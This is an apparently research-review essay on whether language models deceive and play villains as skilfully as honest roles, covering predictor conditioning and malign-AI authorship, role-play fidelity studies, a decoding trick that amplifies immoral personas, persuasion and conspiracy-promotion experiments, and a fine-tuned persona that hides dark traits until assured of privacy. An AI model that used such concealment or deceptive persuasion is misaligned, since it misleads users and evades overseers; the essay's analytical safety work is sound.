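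The simplest answer from supporters of symmetry is that a saboteur uses the same programming language as an engineer. They would expect τ to be close to 1 for skills like programming, since the code has to run either way. They have less reason to be confident about persuasion, because the Assistant learns to win trust by deserving it. Experiments on models that turn hostile after narrow training provide evidence about the size of τ.

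### When skill is evidence about the author

The remaining argument is about which character a model will play. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a prompt as evidence from which a predictor infers the hidden causes of a text. Evidence that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, for example, implies that the treasure is probably there already. The author of a document is also a hidden cause, and the quality of the work is a clue to who the author is. For instance, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly came from a computer by 2022.

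Hubinger and colleagues prompted versions of GPT-3.5 with a title that promised a full solution to the AI alignment problem. Given only the title, the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model began a report that claimed to present a full solution. Attributing the document to ARC changed what the model attempted, or possibly only its stated aim.

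In another sample, the model wrote an article about the future of AI and then named its author as "an AI writer". When the line about the author came at the start of the article instead, the model filled in "Sophia". The model may have recognised the style of its own article as an AI's, but two samples are too few to establish this. Hubinger and colleagues also note that a late line about authorship may itself be typical of AI-written articles, and that the model's later training may have inclined it to call itself an AI.

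The danger comes from asking for too much. Suppose a predictor starts with a 10% probability that an AI wrote the document it is continuing. If the user wants an ordinary essay, and humans and AIs are equally likely to write such essays, the probability stays at 10%. Now the user asks for a full solution to a problem that has defeated every human researcher. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(AI | work) / P(human | work) = [P(work | AI) / P(work | human)] · [P(AI) / P(human)]

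If an AI is 81 times as likely as a human to produce such a solution, the odds that an AI wrote it rise from 1:9 to 81:9, or 9:1, which is a 90% probability. Suppose also that a fifth of these AIs are malign, meaning they would use the document to manipulate its readers.

| Supposed author | Ordinary essay | Work beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 90% | 10% |
| Benign AI | 8% | 72% |
| Malign AI | 2% | 18% |

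The user asked only for better work, but the chance of a malign author rose from 2% to 18%. These numbers are illustrative, and the malign share of AI authors might not stay at a fifth. A malign AI has an extra reason to publish an apparent solution, because people would act on it. If malign AIs were twice as likely as benign ones to publish, they would make up a third of AI authors. With AI authorship still at 90%, the chance of a malign author would then be 30%.

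According to Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor could imitate a malign superintelligence even if its training text contained no writing by one. It would only have to assign some probability to one existing and predict what it would write. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. They compare it to a human researcher trying to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. The researcher would get a lot of it wrong, but following the resulting advice would still be foolish.

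None of this shows that a model plays malign AIs better than benign ones. In the notation of strong symmetry, S(M, c, t) could be the same for both. Only the probability of c given the request changes, and that is closer to propensity than to competence. The argument does, however, limit human characters, including cooperative ones, to the best that people could plausibly do, and only AI characters can go further. A predictor won't write superhuman work in a human's voice if it predicts that no human could have produced it, even when the network has the ability.

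### Asking for skill without malice

Hubinger and colleagues propose several ways to keep the author human, or at least benign. A user could describe a world in which powerful AIs are unlikely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories. They also consider a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to keep working for many years. Developers could also train a model only on older text and ask it about the past, or try to remove everything written by AIs from its training data. If the author has to be an AI, the user could describe a world where developers had built AIs by safer methods.

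All such descriptions have the same problem, because a user can supply only observations, and a powerful AI could fake those. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% probability to a malign AI that already controls what people see and would stage whatever the user describes. If the described events have only a 0.1% chance of happening without such an AI, the probability that the AI staged them is about 91%. Past some point, adding unlikely details to make the described world safer therefore makes the output less safe.

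Another proposal is to divide a large research problem into modest pieces and have the model work on them separately, so that no single piece looks superhuman. But each additional run is another chance of getting a malign author. If that chance is 2% per run, five independent runs have about a 10% chance of including at least one malign author. If it is 18%, the figure is 63%. The risk grows more slowly if the runs are correlated, for example because the predictor already assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to the existence of malign AIs.

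The simplest remedy is to ask for less. A developer can make increasingly improbable requests and stop when the answers stop improving, since going further adds risk but no ability. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this limits what conditioning can do. They think that asking for something no conceivable human society could produce would almost guarantee that the model predicts an AI.

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can tell precisely which condition a prompt sets. A user who writes about ruined chip factories may get text from a world without powerful AIs, or a science-fiction story. If developers respond by trying many prompts and keeping the one with the best-looking output, they are selecting for results they don't understand, as they do in reinforcement learning. Critics also doubt that models reason about authorship as neatly as the theory requires, and point out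 that a useful assistant has to know, to some extent, that it is an AI.

That knowledge could also have the opposite effect. Much of the text about AI describes clumsy chatbots, so a model that takes its character to be an AI might make that character less capable. The link between skill and malice depends on what people have written about AIs, which changes from year to year.

Supporters of symmetry can also appeal to the paper itself, in which Hubinger and colleagues call the prediction orthogonality thesis "basically right" because they think people can steer predictors towards different aims. Skill and malice go together only when the user specifies the skill and leaves the aims open. In the example, evidence that favoured the other authors over malign AIs by 11 to 1 would bring the 18% back to about 2%. That is only about three and a half bits of information.

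Evidence of this kind is hard to find. A statement that the author is honest and wishes the reader well hardly helps, because a malign author would say the same, and the better the author is at scheming, the less such a statement reveals. Good behaviour in post-training has the same weakness if the malign character is clever enough to behave well while developers are watching.

Developers can also shift the prior by changing the training text about AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. These scores measure how often a model behaves badly, not how skilfully, and they differ from the malign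 share in the worked example. But if that share fell by the same factor, from 20% to 4%, the chance of a malign author would drop from 18% to 3.6%, with AI authorship still at 90%.

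## When models play villains badly, is it inability or reluctance?

If models learn villainy mostly from caricatures, their villains should be less convincing than their heroes. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 18 leading chat models from 2025. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they think suppresses the deceit and cruelty that a villain's part requires. If they are right, the models can play villains but are reluctant to, and a better prompt or a little more training could bring out the skill. But a model that had never learned to write a good villain would also get these low scores.

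### Eight hundred characters and a judge

The characters came from CoSER, a collection of scenes from novels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each character with a set of traits and one of four moral levels. Yi and colleagues then chose 200 characters from each level, in 325 scenes, so that villains, though rarer, would count as much as heroes.

The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, gave it the character's profile and the scene, and asked it to stay in the character's persona and tone throughout. In one scene, the model plays Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, who must decide whether to let a court convict an innocent man for Valjean's crimes. In another, it plays Joffrey Baratheon, a cruel boy king riding through a starving city as the crowd turns on him. Yi and colleagues used the actor framing to tell poor acting from a refusal to write something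 immoral. The framing gives a model less reason to refuse a part, but the model can still tone it down.

A second language model acted as the judge. It looked for words, actions and thoughts that didn't fit the character, and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the largest of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances to slip in a longer part.

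One scene in a 2025 preprint by Yi and colleagues brings together Maeve, an ancient queen who manipulates people with charm, and Erawan, a paranoid king whose tower she wants to enter. Claude Opus 4.1, with its reasoning mode on, turned their meeting into a shouting match. The judge took 5 points from Maeve for giving away the location of a key too easily and 3 for snarling. It took 4 points from Erawan for revealing a family secret and 4 for getting physical. If each of them spoke six times, Maeve would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and Erawan 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.5. In a version by GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, the two trade calculated smiles and subtle provocations. Each loses only 4 points, so with six turns each they would both score 3.5.

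The study measures how faithfully a model portrays a character, so it can't show whether the model's villains are competent. In the original story, for example, Maeve tries to seduce Erawan and he turns her away. A faithful portrayal therefore ends with her plan failing, and a model whose Maeve talked her way into the tower might lose points.

### Egoists are almost as hard as villains

| Moral level | Share of the source collection | Mean fidelity |
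|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The largest drop in score, 0.43, occurs when models play egoists, who put themselves first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm. Scores for villains are only 0.09 lower than for egoists. This order holds on average, but GLM-4.6, Kimi K2, o3 and Qwen3-Max played villains slightly better than egoists.

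Each deduction point lowers the score by half a point, so the 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains equals a little more than one deduction point per character, or about one extra minor slip. The gap is modest, but it appeared in all 18 models.

The scarcity of good examples of villains in text can't explain most of the decline in the table. Egoists are more common than paragons in the collection but still score half a point lower. Villains are rare in it, so scarcity could explain at most the small further drop from egoists to villains, unless novels are a poor guide to the rest of what models read.

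Changing the prompt from "you are playing the role of" a character to "you are the character" made almost no difference, and nor did letting the model reason first. Across seven models with an optional reasoning mode, villains scored 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it. Yi and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make a model more cautious, but a difference of 0.02 is too small to need an explanation. The result does count against the idea that models play villains badly only because they can't plan the lines first.

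### Rage in place of cunning

In their preprint, Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced manipulation with open aggression, as Claude did with Maeve. The average deduction was 3.41 points for characters with negative traits, 3.23 for those with neutral traits and 3.16 for those with positive ones. Hypocritical and deceitful villains lost about 3.5 points, and cruel ones 3.3. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than plain aggression, so models playing villains fall back on aggression.

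The easiest villains fit this fairly well. Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, lost only 1.29 points on average, while John Beecham, the withdrawn and paranoid killer in *The Alienist*, lost 3.88.

Reluctance explains other figures in the preprint less well. Loyal paragons lost 3.43 points, more than cruel villains did, and no safety training discourages loyalty. Loyalty and deceit may both be hard to play because they depend on how a character treats particular people over a whole conversation, while a character can show cruelty in a single line. The traits also leave a lot unexplained. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate lost 3.70 points and Lilith 1.89.

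### Good chatbots and good villains

Yi and colleagues also support their explanation by comparing villain scores with the Arena leaderboard, which ranks chat models by people's votes between pairs of answers. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but tenth on the Arena. Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode tied for first on the Arena but ranked fourteenth at playing villains. They conclude that the skills of a helpful chatbot differ from those of a good villain, and that the two may even conflict.

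That conclusion requires the leaderboard to predict how well models play heroes better than it predicts how well they play villains, and there is little evidence that it does. Across the 18 models, the correlation between Arena score and fidelity is 0.04 for villains and 0.23 for paragons. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to role-play of either kind. The Arena scores also span only 71 points, from 1380 to 1451. On the usual Elo scale, the top model would beat the bottom one about 60% of the time, so small differences in rank mean very little.

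Skill at playing heroes predicts skill at playing villains better, with a correlation of 0.54. Qwen3-Max, which came last at both, accounts for part of this, and without it the correlation falls below 0.4. Still, the figures suggest a general talent for role-play more than a trade-off between playing good characters and playing bad ones.

Yi and colleagues single out the Claude models for their strong safety training. These models' scores do drop more than most when they play villains instead of paragons, by an average of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the other 14 models. But the largest drop, 0.85, is for DeepSeek-V3, which the paper doesn't list among the highly aligned models. The study doesn't measure how much safety training each model received, so this evidence rests on the developers' reputations.

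### How to tell the unable from the unwilling

Separating ability from willingness requires knowing both how often the model succeeded and whether it really tried. Suppose a model playing a swindler succeeds in 50 of 100 tasks, and in 30 of the 50 failures it declines or softens the part until no swindle is left. It then made 70 real attempts and succeeded in 71% of them. If the same model succeeds in 71% of equally difficult tasks as an honest broker, the whole 21-point gap between the two roles comes from reluctance.

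The 71% figure assumes that softened attempts never succeed. If 20% of them do, they account for 6 of the successes, leaving 44 in 70 real attempts, or 63%. Even if they all fail, the model may have held back on the hardest tasks, in which case 71% overstates its ability. Had it really tried all 100 tasks, it could have failed or succeeded at all 30 it avoided, so its true rate is between 50% and 80%. Whoever decides which attempts were softened also shouldn't know which ones succeeded, or they will tend to mistake failure for a lack of effort.

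Something similar could explain the fidelity scores. Suppose a model scores 3.21 on villains, the same as on paragons, when it commits to the part, and 1.5 when it softens the part. Softening about 35% of its villains would bring their average down to 2.62. A model that played every villain slightly worse could have the same average. In principle the spread of scores could distinguish the two, because only the first model would have a cluster of very low scores.

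A more direct method is to remove the reluctance and test the model again. If it plays villains far better after a change too small to teach it much, such as a short instruction, it probably had the skill already. If it improves only after long training on examples of villainy, it may have learned the skill in training.

Villains may also just be harder to play, for people as well as for models, because deceit takes extra work. Yi and colleagues did not compare the models with human actors or writers. They also did not test any model before its assistant training, which is the obvious way to check a claim about what that training does.

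### One model at three stages of training

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, came closer to that check. They assembled profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral. Some came from well-known films, series and games, and a language model invented the rest. Five open-weight models played the characters in interviews and in longer scenes with three characters. Scenes with at least two immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than other scenes, on a scale where the average model scored about 30.

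The model did not play famous villains clearly better than invented ones, which weakens the simplest form of the scarcity argument. A model could still lack good examples of villains in general.

For one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, Jun and colleagues compared versions from three successive stages of post-training. In the first, the developers train it on examples of good answers. In the second, they show it pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people or other models prefer. In the third, they reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The scores for fidelity to the character's profile were:

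| After training on | Moral characters | Immoral characters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of good answers | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| Preferred answers | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |
| Checkable problems | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 |

The gap in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. Preference training then nearly halved fidelity for immoral characters but barely changed it for moral ones. Yi and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern, and the result is the best evidence for it so far.

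This evidence comes from a single model family, and even the earliest version had already learned to be an assistant. Nobody tested the pure predictor on these roles, so its villains might have scored better or worse than 13.44. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Preference training rewards whatever the judges of the answers liked, and they may have liked warmth and tidy resolutions as well as harmlessness. It raised the immoral scenes' storyline score from 26.66 to 39.95, even though the villains in them became less faithful.

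Jun and colleagues also rewrote the profiles to reverse each character's morals. When moral characters became immoral, Qwen3-235B's score in the longer scenes fell from 38.06 to 15.89. When immoral characters became moral, it rose only from 29.66 to 33.13. Rewriting only the goal in the moral profiles produced about half of the drop, so morality matters even when the rest of the profile stays the same. But the converted villains scored far below the original ones (15.89 against 29.66), which suggests that the rewriting itself damaged the characters. For example, a gentle man's relationships and skills may not make sense once his goal is to harm everyone he knows.

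### Bringing the villain out without retraining

Jun and colleagues then tried to recover the missing villainy while leaving the model's weights alone. Their method runs the model twice for every token. The first run uses the character's full profile, and the second uses a version without the immoral parts. For James Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, the second profile omits his aim of building a criminal empire but keeps his control over his emotions. The method then exaggerates the difference between the two runs:

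z = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean)

Here z_full and z_clean are the log probabilities of a possible next token in the two runs, and α sets how far to exaggerate the difference between them. Jun and colleagues used α = 1. Suppose Moriarty tells the truth with probability 0.4 and lies with probability 0.2 under the full profile, and that these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05 under the clean profile. Each option's new weight is its full-profile probability squared, divided by its clean-profile probability. The truth gets 0.16/0.6, or about 0.27, and the lie gets 0.04/0.05, or 0.8, so the lie goes from half as likely as the truth to three times as likely.

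With this method, the fidelity of Qwen3-8B's immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38, slightly above the 13.91 for its moral characters. For Mistral-Small, another of the five models, the gap in fidelity between moral and immoral characters shrank from 11.34 to 1.84. The models received no new examples of villainy, only a stronger push towards the profile they already had. Much of the original weakness must therefore have been a failure to express something the network could represent. An instruction to stay in character helped much less. It raised Qwen3-8B's overall score for immoral scenes from 18.88 to 19.70, compared with 22.57 for the new method, and lowered the score for moral scenes.

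The AI judge raised its marks when Jun and colleagues amplified the immoral parts, which suggests that its own assistant training hadn't simply led it to mark down villainy. It could still have a mistaken idea of how a schemer behaves. Human raters also scored the immoral characters below the moral ones at the start, but they saw less improvement after the amplification. On a five-point scale, their marks for Qwen3-8B's immoral characters rose from 2.69 to 3.25, but those for Mistral-Small's rose only from 3.39 to 3.47. The AI judge may have rewarded visible signs of the profile that people thought less important.

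Replacing the judge with a model trained for role-play doesn't look like an easy remedy. In *PersonaEval* (2025), a test of how well language models identify roles, training on role-play data didn't improve models and sometimes made them worse. Upgrading the underlying model helped more consistently.

### Too agreeable to play an ordinary customer

Performance drops steeply when models play egoists, which suggests that the problem is broader than harmful content. A selfish uncle who wants the larger bedroom, for example, is not dangerous. If post-training makes a model accommodating in general, the model should also be worse at playing characters who are merely busy, vague or unpersuaded.

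Researchers who use language models to imitate users of other AI systems have run into this problem. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), GPT-4o played a user who needed help with a coding problem, but it gave simple, direct instructions that led the assistant to the solution. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the users' side of conversations behaved more like a real user and stayed in its role better. GPT-4o could presumably describe a vague or impatient customer, so the difference probably comes more from habit and practice than from knowledge of people.

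*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes, which gives it the kind of human baseline that the villain studies lack. The simulated customers failed to lose interest in the particular cases where the real customers did, so the problem was more than a slight, uniform excess of niceness. Declining to buy something is neither deceitful nor cruel, so a filter against harmful content would be an odd explanation. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) attributes this sort of agreeableness to the training that makes a model a pleasant assistant.

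Pure predictors have been compared with post-trained models on opinions, though not on villains. *SimBench* (2025) scores 13 pairs of models, each a predictor and its post-trained version, on how well they reproduce people's answers to a range of questions. Post-training improved scores on questions where most people agree and lowered them where opinion is divided. It seems to pull a model towards a typical respondent, which might make it worse at playing villains, but also at playing other atypical characters, such as an unusually stubborn customer.

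### What extra training recovers

Training on role-play improves a model's portrayals but tends to weaken its safeguards. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on 95 separate roles. The average role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, while a score for safe behaviour on harmful requests fell from 98.5 to 74.8. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) examines the effect of villains' dialogue specifically. As its share of the training data rose from zero to half, the model's command of its roles' knowledge and style improved steadily and its safety scores declined.

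These results fit either explanation. Training on more villains might teach the model how villains talk, which would mean it had lacked the skill. It might equally teach the model that villainy is now acceptable, and the fall in safety shows that the model did become somewhat less restrained. A cleaner test would train a second copy on the same amount of harmless dialogue between heroes, to see how much its portrayal of villains improves from practice at acting in general.

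*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) reports how models answered a questionnaire on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Their scores rose modestly when the situation only hinted that a dark personality would be welcome, and rose further when the prompt told them to appear bad. A direct instruction leaves little room for learning, so inability was not what had kept the scores lower before. However, describing oneself as manipulative on a questionnaire is much easier than manipulating someone.

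*ANCHOR* (2026) used the same questionnaire to compare two dark characters played by Qwen3-235B. One came from prompting the model to play someone with dark traits, the other from training it on 598 examples of how such a person would respond. Each character took the questionnaire twice, once under ordinary conditions and once after being told that the results were for internal use and that it could be honest. The prompted character admitted to its dark traits both times. The trained character's scores were low under ordinary conditions and about one point higher after the assurance.

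The researchers interpret this as concealment, which Claude's Maeve failed to manage. If they are right, fewer than 600 examples turned an overt villain into a discreet one. Training on so few examples probably drew on an understanding of hypocrites that the model already had. But the training may instead have changed the model only in part. An ordinary helpful Assistant also gives low scores on such a questionnaire, so the model may have kept answering as the Assistant until the promise of privacy brought out the darker character.

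## The same model on both sides of the same task

Acting scores and questionnaire answers can't show whether a schemer played by a model would get what he wants from a real victim. A more direct test is to have the same model take both sides of the same task. It might argue for the right answer to a quiz question in one conversation and for the wrong answer in another, while researchers count how often the listener agrees. If the model deceives people as competently as it informs them, it should do equally well on both sides after researchers adjust for any difference in difficulty.

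In these experiments the researchers tell the model which side to take, so the results measure how well it can play that side, not how likely it is to choose it. Huang, Sun and colleagues measured the tendency to deceive in *DeceptionBench*. They wrote 150 scenarios, such as one in which a salesperson decides whether to conceal a defect, and looked for deceit in the model's stated thoughts and its answers, sometimes after promising rewards or making threats. Such a test doesn't measure how skilfully the model deceives, because it counts clumsy and clever lies equally.

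### Allowing for the rules

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version of the game Among Us that language models play entirely in text. Most players are Crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or by voting out the Impostors hidden among them. The Impostors try to kill the Crewmates without getting caught. If the designer adds an Impostor or gives the crew more tasks, the Impostors will win more often, even if they are no better at lying. So a gap between a model's win rates in the two roles doesn't by itself show that the model is more skilled at one of them.

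The remedy is to have a reference panel of other players take the same roles. Here are some invented results from a game with loyal players and traitors:

| Player | Wins as loyal player | Wins as traitor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference panel | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Model A | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Model B | 75% | 30% | 45 points |

Model A's win rate is 30 points lower when it plays a traitor than when it plays a loyal role, but the panel's drops by the same amount. Model B's gap is 15 points wider than the panel's, which suggests that it really is better at loyal play than at treachery.

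The same correction works in the notation of item response theory. Let θ₊ and θ₋ be a player's ability on the honest and hostile sides, and b₊ and b₋ the difficulty of each side. With a = 1, the log odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal ability minus difficulty. The gap between a model's two sides is then

(θ₊ − θ₋) − (b₊ − b₋)

The panel's gap contains the same difficulty term, b₊ − b₋, so subtracting one gap from the other cancels it. Odds are also safer than percentages when one side succeeds nearly every time. A rise from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds of success, while a rise from 50% to 55% increases them by about a fifth.

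After the subtraction, the result measures only how lopsided the model is compared with the panel. A panel of other chat models would hide any weakness at lying that they all share, and so would difficulty ratings based on their scores. A panel of people avoids that problem, but people may also be bad at lying or unwilling to do it.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. While answering, 354 exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 354 exchanged messages with a human persuader, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the study randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers.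 To address people's unwillingness to lie, the study also paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were pushing.

People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For the paid human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, and its lead was larger when it was lying (10.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5).

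Both kinds of persuader did far worse when arguing for wrong answers, but much of that gap is unrelated to their skill. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so a persuader everyone ignored would have "succeeded" about 70% of the time with right answers and 30% with wrong ones.

A fairer measure compares people who heard a persuader with people who worked alone, whose odds of getting a question right were about 2.4 to 1. The odds doubled to 4.7 to 1 when Claude argued for the right answer and nearly halved, to 1.2 to 1, when it argued for the wrong one. Claude therefore changed the odds by almost the same factor in both directions. So did the human persuaders, who multiplied the odds by 1.5 when arguing for the right answer and divided them by 1.4 when arguing for the wrong one.

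A follow-up study with DeepSeek v3 used finance and conspiracy questions instead of forecasts. DeepSeek multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.7 when it was honest and divided them by about 2.2 when it was lying. Liu and colleagues warn that an honest persuader has little room to improve people's answers when they already know most of them, and that using odds may not completely correct for this. Even so, neither model looks capable as a helper but weak as a deceiver.

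Part of Claude's lead over people may come from its style. It wrote about five times as many words and used words like "absolutely" and "definitely" more often, which went along with greater success. An honest adviser and a liar can both write this way, so this skill should transfer easily from one role to the other.

Claude's lies became somewhat less persuasive as the quiz went on. The share of people who accepted its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers hardly changed. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human liars saw no such drop. A schemer that deals with the same person over a long period may therefore need more than the ability to win a single argument.

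### Where the advantage of truth comes from

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined when being right helps a persuader. People first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. Then they discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend.

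In the first of four experiments, GPT-4.5 advised 123 students. Each student's fifth conversation was about a question the student felt unsure of, and the model always took the side opposite the student's. It won students over to wrong answers 82% of the time and to right answers 76% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model was therefore about as persuasive when it lied as when it told the truth to students with no firm opinion.

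The fourth experiment used questions on which people felt about 90% sure. This time GPT-5 or another participant did the persuading, and the final conversations of 263 people provided the main results. Here they are beside those from the quiz:

| Persuader | Success with right answers | Success with wrong answers | Gap | Odds for right answers, relative to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 89% | 46% | 43 points | about 9 times |
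| Paid people, quiz | 85% | 35% | 50 points | about 10 times |
| GPT-5, confident listeners | 78% | 63% | 15 points | about 2 times |
| People, confident listeners | 65% | 33% | 32 points | about 4 times |

In both studies, the gap between the two roles is narrower for the model than for people. The 17-point difference between GPT-5 and people could be due to chance, and in the quiz the difference almost disappears when measured in odds. But if assistant training had made models much worse at defending falsehoods, their gaps should be wider than people's.

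People are an imperfect baseline, however. In the fourth experiment they did best, at 74%, when defending the right answer to a question they had first got wrong, and worst, at 26%, when defending a wrong answer they had themselves rejected. Many people may argue badly for something they believe is false. If so, their large gap reflects poor lying as well as a hard task, and subtracting it makes GPT-5 look better than it should.

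Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with its listener. Being right raised the model's success rate by only about one percentage point when listeners were 50% confident, but by about 17 points when they were 90% confident. The advantage grew largely because listeners who already knew the right answer were harder to persuade. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's estimated success rate fell from 82% to 60% with listeners who were correct, but only from 83% to 77% with those who were wrong.

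The advantage also appeared only in conversation. In the third experiment, some people saw only a message that named an answer as correct without giving reasons. Among those who never learned whether their answers were right, such messages changed people's minds 25% of the time when true and 32% of the time when false. When a model argued the case, the figures were 81% and 48%.

Some falsehoods are hard for even a skilful speaker to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half the size it will have on day 10. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more by day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave in 54% of the time. No valid calculation gives day 5, so this failure comes from the task. Across all the experiments, models abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations where they defended a falsehood and in only one of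 the 1,467 where they defended the truth.

Giving in reduces the average success of liars, but GPT-5, the more recent model, never gave in during its 702 conversations. This was partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused most of the surrenders. Human persuaders gave in 6.4% of the time.

How well a liar did over several conversations depended on whether the victim found out. In the second experiment, where nobody learned the right answers along the way, GPT-4.5 succeeded with the next question 89% of the time after defending four wrong answers in a row and 90% of the time after defending four right ones. In the first experiment, where students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% and 95%.

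Even students who noticed that the adviser was unreliable could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the always-wrong adviser 5.7 for making honest mistakes and 5.9 for following instructions to mislead. A schemer could therefore still pass for an error-prone helper after people notice that its advice is wrong.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If listeners' own knowledge protects them, truth should have little advantage with people who haven't made up their minds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans in four studies (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, rated its truth from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it, and then rated it again. An automated fact-checker judged about nine in ten of the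 theories false.

The table shows how many points, on average, each model moved people towards the side it had to defend.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

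The first two rows show no reliable difference between the sides. Costello and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-4o to ignore almost all of its safeguards, but it promoted conspiracies about as well as the standard model. The standard model already tried to persuade people in 97% of these conversations, so the training had little reluctance to remove.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points, while its effect against them hardly changed. The model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. They account for roughly 3 of the 7 points. Most of the rest came from the loss of false claims, since the model had only 64% of the standard model's effect even when it did argue for the theory.

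An honest speaker has more good evidence, but a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. When listeners were uncertain, these advantages roughly cancelled out. If an experiment forbids invention, a model will look worse at promoting falsehoods because the character it plays is restricted, not because the model lacks skill.

These studies had no human persuaders, but the three newest models in the table can be compared with one another. Claude moved people 6 points further when promoting conspiracies than when opposing them, and Grok moved them 2 points further. Gemini moved people 9 points further when opposing conspiracies. Individual models may well be more persuasive on one side, but it isn't the same side for all of them.

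Reluctance may explain part of Gemini's weaker result, since it argued for the theory in only 88% of the relevant conversations. If belief fell by 14.4 points in the other 12%, as it did with GPT-4o, Gemini must have raised belief by about 20 points when it did argue for the theory. Reluctance would then account for 4 of the 9 points.

A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, shows why it matters whether a model attempts the deception it is asked for. When asked to promote a conspiracy theory, it lowered belief in the theory by 14 points. It followed the instruction only 21% of the time and usually argued against the theory instead, so the result doesn't show how well it can deceive.

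Arguing for the truth did better on two other measures. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People started at about 55 on average, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The fourth study also measured what people would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what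 they share because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. So a schemer who needs his victim to repeat a lie has a harder task than one who only needs the victim to believe it.

### Debates between two copies

In the experiments so far, only the person being lied to answered the liar. Debate adds an opponent. One copy of a model defends the right answer, another defends the wrong one, and a judge chooses between them.

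Speaking order can favour one debater regardless of which answer is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) therefore includes a second version of each debate with the answers swapped. The debater who speaks first argues for answer 1 in one version and answer 2 in the other, so both answers get the same benefit, if any, from going first.

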